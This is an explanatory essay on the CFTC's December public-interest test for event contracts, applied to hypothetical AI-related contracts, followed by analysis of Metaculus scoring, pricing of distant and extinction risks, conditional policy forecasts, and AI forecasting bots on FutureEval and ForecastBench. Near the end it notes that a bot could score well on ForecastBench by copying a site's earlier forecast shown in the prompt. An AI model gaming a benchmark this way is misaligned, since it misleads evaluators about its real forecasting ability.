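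The rule of 4 December deals with which contracts the CFTC can ban. The 2010 law lets the agency prohibit an event contract that is contrary to the public interest, but only if the contract involves unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, or a similar activity named in an agency rule. In 2024 the agency proposed a categorical ban on contracts in the listed areas. Its chairman, Michael Selig, withdrew the proposal in February 2026 and called it a "frolic into merit regulation" in a release reproduced in Mondo Visione's *CFTC Withdraws Event Contracts Rule Proposal And Staff Sports Event Contracts Advisory* (2026).

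CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026), which summarises the CFTC's press release 9334-26, describes the new rule as a two-step test. The agency first determines whether a contract involves a listed activity. If it does, the agency decides whether the contract is contrary to the public interest, and if so, no registered exchange may list it. Gayed reports that, under the final text, a contract "involves" an activity only if something that happens in that activity determines the payout. In the June proposal's football example, a contract on how many touchdowns a player scores involves gaming, but a contract on attendance at the same game doesn't, because people's decisions to buy tickets determine the result.

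At the second step, the CFTC weighs the contract's usefulness against its dangers. The June version of Appendix F, the guidance attached to the rule, has a long list of considerations, none of them decisive alone:

- A contract gains from helping people hedge a risk or from a price that informs business decisions. It also gains if a ban would probably push trading to less supervised foreign sites.
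- It loses if its terms are ambiguous, if someone could easily manipulate the result, or if only insiders who may not trade know anything useful.
- Contracts on terrorism, assassination and war are "highly likely" to fail, partly because a payout could encourage violence.

An exchange can certify that its own contract complies and list it on the next business day. According to CoinLab, a review must begin within 10 days of listing and may take up to 90 days. KPMG noted in the summer that a contract could trade before the CFTC decided to ban it, and these deadlines would allow about 100 days of such trading. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, so it can't take effect before February 2027. On 3 December the CFTC also proposed limits on advertising, "risk-free" bonuses and the use of credit cards to fund accounts, but these limits aren't yet binding.

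### Two AI contracts under the December test

The results here are inferences from the December rule and the June version of Appendix F, not CFTC decisions.

Suppose Polymarket US lists a contract on whether a company will release a named AI model before 1 July. The payout depends on the company's decision, and releasing a model isn't ordinarily a crime, an act of war or a game. The contract would therefore pass at the first step, and the CFTC would never consider the public-interest factors. This is slightly odd, because a few employees may know the date in advance, and those factors are partly meant to address concentrated inside knowledge. The exchange would still have to show that the contract isn't easy to manipulate, and the general ban on trading with misappropriated information would apply.

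A contract that pays if an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down a US power grid before the same date would also involve a listed activity, because such an attack is a federal crime and possibly terrorism, whether or not the attacker uses AI. The contract would almost certainly fail the second step. An attacker could buy Yes and profit from the damage, or buy No to make an attack look unlikely. Anyone who knows of a plot should tell the authorities instead of trading on it. The contract would also be difficult to settle, since investigators might need months to establish how much of the attack depended on AI.

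A differently worded contract could fare better. The June guidance is much more favourable to contracts on general crime rates over long periods, so a contract on the annual number of reported AI-enabled frauds might survive review. A contract on whether Congress will pass a law in response to AI-enabled attacks probably wouldn't face review, because its payout would depend on a legislative vote. The December rule doesn't cover Polymarket's international platform, which could offer even the power-grid contract to traders outside the US if its own rules allowed it.

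## What markets and Metaculus can say about AI development and risk

US regulators would almost certainly ban a contract on an AI-enabled attack on the power grid, but Metaculus can ask about such an attack because nobody stands to collect money from it. In a market, trading combines people's opinions and gives them a reason to be careful. Metaculus has no trading, so it combines opinions with a formula and encourages care with a scoring system.

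### How Metaculus produces a forecast

The main figure on a question's page is the community prediction. For a yes/no question, this is the median of users' current forecasts, weighted towards the most recent. Metaculus numbers the forecasts from oldest to newest and gives forecast *n* a weight proportional to *e*^√*n*. With 100 forecasters, the newest ten have about 43% of the weight, so the figure can move quickly when active users change their minds. One extreme forecast has little effect. If three users say 20%, 60% and 80%, and the first drops to 1%, the median stays at 60%. The calculation leaves out bots by default.

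A trader with a million dollars can move a market price much further than one with a hundred, but on Metaculus each would have one forecast. This protects the community prediction from a rich person with a bad theory, but it also keeps someone who knows much more than everyone else from moving it very far.

Metaculus scores forecasters with a logarithmic rule. On a yes/no question, the Baseline score at any moment is

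100 × (1 + log₂ *p*),

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A forecast of 50% scores zero either way. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses the example of someone who believes an event has an 80% chance. Under the formula, her scores would be:

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +26 | −32 | +15 |
| 80% | +68 | −132 | +28 |
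| 95% | +93 | −332 | +8 |
| 99% | +99 | −564 | −34 |

She does best on average by posting the 80% she believes, and the same holds for any other belief *q*. Raising the forecast *p* slightly adds to her expected score in proportion to *q*/*p*, because the event may happen, and subtracts in proportion to (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), because it may not. The gain exceeds the loss until *p* reaches *q*, after which the loss is larger, so her expected score is highest at *p* = *q*.

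Metaculus averages a user's score over the question's planned lifetime, even if the question resolves early. This matters for AI milestones because a question on whether a company will release a model by December can resolve Yes in March but No only in December. If Metaculus averaged only the days before the answer was known, a user could game the score by starting near 100% and dropping later. An early Yes would count only her high forecasts, while a No would average them with many low ones. To prevent this, Metaculus gives a score of zero to each day between an early resolution and the planned closing date.

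Tournament prizes slightly weaken the incentive to forecast honestly. Metaculus divides the prize money in proportion to the square of each entrant's total Peer score, which compares her forecasts with those of other entrants. Squaring rewards risk, because an even chance of 0 or 200 points has twice the expected square of a certain 100. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" when a tournament has many independent questions. Questions about AI progress are often not independent, because one unexpectedly good model can settle several at once. Metaculus gives closely related questions less weight, which should help.

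### The AI questions people can bet on or answer

Real-money markets on AI mostly concern which company is ahead. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026) counted dozens of AI markets on Polymarket and Kalshi, with $25 million in volume on which labs would have the top models on certain dates. By comparison, one Polymarket contract on Donald Trump winning the 2024 election drew $818 million.

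Kalshi's "Best AIs this week?" markets settle on the rankings of Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. A former chief technology officer of Metaculus argues in Asterisk that the AI markets are not good enough to help anyone choose a supplier or write a regulation. He now runs a company that provides AI forecasts, so he has an interest in the comparison, but his criticism of the weekly markets seems right, because a lab can lead a popularity ranking for a week without having made any advance that matters to a regulator.

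Metaculus can host questions that take longer to resolve. Its best-known question on general AI is when a single system will be able to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and do very well on set tests of knowledge and programming. Assembling the car requires robotics, so the forecast date could be years later than the date when AI can do most office work. People who quote the forecast as the arrival date of "AGI" usually don't mention the robotics requirement.

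Questions like this are hard to settle as well as to forecast. Metaculus's staff decide the outcome, though for some important questions they name a person or group in advance to decide. They can also annul a question whose wording turns out not to fit events. Forecasters then miss out on some points they might have earned, whereas a market with millions of dollars locked in it has to pay someone.

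Company employees are a further problem for markets on model releases. Suppose Yes on a June release trades at $0.60 and an engineer learns that the company has postponed it to August. She can buy No at $0.40 and collect $1. Her trades make the price more accurate, which helps people who only read it. But the people who sold to her lose money, and if this happens often they will stop offering good prices. An employee may also be able to delay a release herself. On Metaculus, the same engineer could gain only points and perhaps a share of a prize, so she has less reason to misuse or reveal what she knows.

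### Events that are far away, or that nobody survives

Long waits make prices harder to read as probabilities. At 4% interest, a dollar in ten years is worth about $0.676 today. A trader who sees a 20% chance of an event a decade away would pay at most 0.20 × $0.676, or about $0.135, for a Yes token held until it resolves.

Market prices can overstate distant risks as well as understate them, because waiting for a payout reduces what a trader would pay for either Yes or No. Suppose a trader believes an event has a 20% chance of happening, and the wait reduces what he would pay by about a third. He would pay about $0.135 for Yes instead of $0.20, and about $0.54 for No instead of $0.80. Yes and No together cost about $1, so No costs $0.54 when Yes costs $0.46. At any Yes price between $0.135 and $0.46, he has no reason to buy either token. A market could therefore stay at 40% for years even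 if every trader in it believed 20%.

An exchange could fix much of this by investing the collateral and paying the interest to token holders. At 4% interest, a winning $1 token would pay $1.48 after ten years, and Yes and No would again be worth $0.20 and $0.80 to him. But the rate has to match what traders could earn elsewhere, and someone who expects AI to transform the economy may expect to earn far more than 4% on stocks.

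Interest doesn't help with markets on extinction, because nobody would be alive to redeem the Yes token. Even a trader who puts the risk at 30% has no financial reason to buy one, while the No token pays whenever its owner is alive to spend the money. The price of Yes should therefore be close to zero whatever traders believe, so a low price wouldn't be evidence that they feel safe.

For a catastrophe that people survive, the market price could overstate or understate the probability. Some traders might overpay for Yes as insurance, while others might doubt that the exchange would still exist to pay them.

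Metaculus forecasters don't have to lock up money, but their points have the same weakness on extinction questions. If humanity survives, a user who believes the risk is 10% scores about 85 for posting that forecast and nearly 100 for posting 0.1%, the lowest Metaculus accepts. If extinction happened, the second forecast would score far worse, but she would not be alive to receive the score. Honest forecasts on this question therefore depend on her wanting to be useful. That is probably a stronger motive on Metaculus than on a betting site, but the scoring rule doesn't reinforce it. The 0.1% floor also prevents anyone from reporting a risk of one in a million.

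Forecasters can also ask about nearer events that bear on the risk, such as whether an AI-enabled cyberattack will cause $1 billion in damage by 2028. Traders could collect their winnings on these questions, which they couldn't do after human extinction, and forecasters could build up a record of accuracy. Someone would still have to judge how much such an attack should change an estimate of extinction risk, and neither a market nor a forecasting score would test that judgement.

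### Forecasting what a policy would do

Governments would like to know whether a law would reduce the danger from AI. A market could issue nested tokens to estimate the probability of a catastrophe given that the law passes. On Metaculus, users can forecast this directly through conditional pairs, giving one probability if the law passes and another if it doesn't. Metaculus annuls the forecast for the case that doesn't occur.

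Both methods can make a good law look harmful. Suppose evidence about AI is equally likely to turn out alarming or reassuring, and that the law halves the risk in either case:

| | Alarming evidence | Reassuring evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe without the law | 20% | 2% |
| Risk of catastrophe with the law | 10% | 1% |

Perfectly informed forecasters would put the risk at about 9% if the law passes and about 5% if it doesn't. Legislators mostly pass the law when the situation is already bad, so it appears to nearly double the risk. The forecasts correctly estimate the risk in each case, but the government wanted to know how the law itself would change the risk.

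Separate forecasts for alarming and reassuring evidence would solve the problem in this example, but in practice nobody can list everything that affects both the law and the danger. A government could also remove these influences on the law by deciding at random whether to pass it, but it is hard to imagine one doing this with a major AI law. Metaculus therefore has this problem as much as a market does. According to Asterisk, the people Metaculus's conditional questions were meant to inform have not adopted them either.

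### How accurate the forecasts have been

Forecasts on ordinary questions have a good record. *The knowability of the future*, a study of about one million resolved contracts on four platforms, found that prices were well calibrated, meaning that events priced at a given probability happened about that often. EconoTimes (2026), describing what appears to be the published version, added that forecasts were systematically too high or too low in some highly consequential areas.

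It is unclear how far this applies to AI. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) examined calibration by topic on Kalshi and Polymarket, but it grouped technology launches with celebrity events and meme markets under "Other". Its comparison of the two platforms covers only three topics.

Mancino, Sevim and colleagues (2026), in *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets*, studied whether money on Polymarket goes to markets with informative prices or just to famous ones. For 679 resolved markets among the 1,000 with the highest volume, they compared the price a week before resolution with the outcome. In 515 of them, which had 68.2% of the money, the price was within 25 cents of the final payout, with an average error of about 3 cents. Another 19 heavily traded markets had 22.1% of the money and an average error of 55 cents.

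The 3-cent figure overstates the markets' accuracy because the researchers chose that group for its small errors. Their numbers imply an average error of about 16 cents across all 679 markets. They call the 515 markets "well-calibrated", but one outcome can't show whether a forecast was calibrated. Trump's contract stood at $0.667 a week before the 2024 election, which put it in the group with large errors, although a two-in-three chance may have been a reasonable estimate. The 2024 presidential election accounts for 79% of the money in the 19 markets. The study therefore shows that people bet heavily on uncertain events, but it doesn't show that attention made prices less accurate.

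Small probabilities matter most for AI risk, and contracts on them are expensive to trade relative to their price. Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, measured the gap between the best offers to buy and sell in 600 Polymarket markets. The median gap was about 18% of the price for contracts below $0.10, against 4% for those near $0.50. Dubach measured the cost of trading but not how often the long shots won, so the result doesn't show whether they are overpriced.

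In cents, the gap is smaller for long shots, at about 0.9 cents on a $0.05 contract compared with 2 cents on a $0.50 contract. That is precise enough for most purposes, but not for distinguishing a 0.2% risk of disaster from a 0.8% risk, a fourfold difference that changes the price by less than one cent.

The best recent comparison of markets with other forecasts, *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), does not include Metaculus. It used Brier scores, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Across 56 state and district contracts in the 2024 US election, Polymarket scored 0.040 and Kalshi 0.041, compared with 0.046 for The Economist's polling model and 0.053 for FiveThirtyEight's. All the contracts were for one election, so a single national polling error could explain much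 of the difference.

An Asterisk article tried to compare Metaculus with real-money markets but found too few shared questions. Metaculus claims in *Less Noise, More Truth* that it beat such markets on the 2022 US midterms. An older analysis, *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets*, compared 64 shared questions and found Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.084 for Metaculus and 0.107 for Manifold, which uses play money. The questions were not a random sample, and the result doesn't apply to Polymarket, where mistakes cost real money.

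Asterisk found that markets lasting 90 days or more were more accurate when they had more volume, on both Polymarket and Kalshi, but found no significant relationship for shorter ones. Long-running AI markets might therefore improve with more traders, though the long wait for a payout will probably keep many away.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI agents from Gnosis and from Olas, a project for autonomous software agents, have traded on the prediction market Omen and its successor, Presagio. Gnosis also wrote a software library that connects such agents to Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus. In 2024 the builders reported accuracy figures of 65% and 79%, which are now mainly of historical interest and did not measure whether the agents made money.

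To profit, an agent has to be right more often than the prices it pays imply. An agent that buys one Yes token in each of ten markets at $0.90 spends $9. If it is right eight times, it gets back $8 and loses $1, despite being 80% accurate. Another agent could buy ten tokens at $0.10, be right only twice and double its money.

Some newer systems seem to manage this. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander described meeting a founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Such a profit is more impressive than an accuracy figure because it takes prices into account, although founders whose systems lost money had less reason to talk about their results.

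Metaculus runs a more systematic test called FutureEval. It gives the same questions to bots and to its Pros, a group of selected human forecasters, and hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported how the best bots scored as a team against the Pros. A negative score means that the Pros did better:

| Season | Bot team's score per question |
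|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to show that the Pros were better (*p* = 0.935). Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding mostly weaker bots didn't help.

Bots have caught up faster than Metaculus expected. Its review *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), which covers work up to May, still gave the Pros a large lead and, by extending the trend, projected that simple bots would overtake them around June 2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled humans on its own test, ForecastBench (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). That result needs some caution because half the questions in each round come from markets and forecasting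 sites, and *The Copier Line* points out that forecasters see the site's own earlier forecast in the prompt. A bot could do fairly well on those questions by copying it.

These results mostly concern events a few months away. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives typical examples, such as the average US petrol price in April 2026 and how warm March would be by historical standards. Forecasters can learn from hundreds of such questions a year, but hardly anyone has a track record on ten-year questions about AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters. A bot that learned to answer them perfectly would still give the 9% and 5% from the AI law example, unless someone asked it directly what the law would cause.
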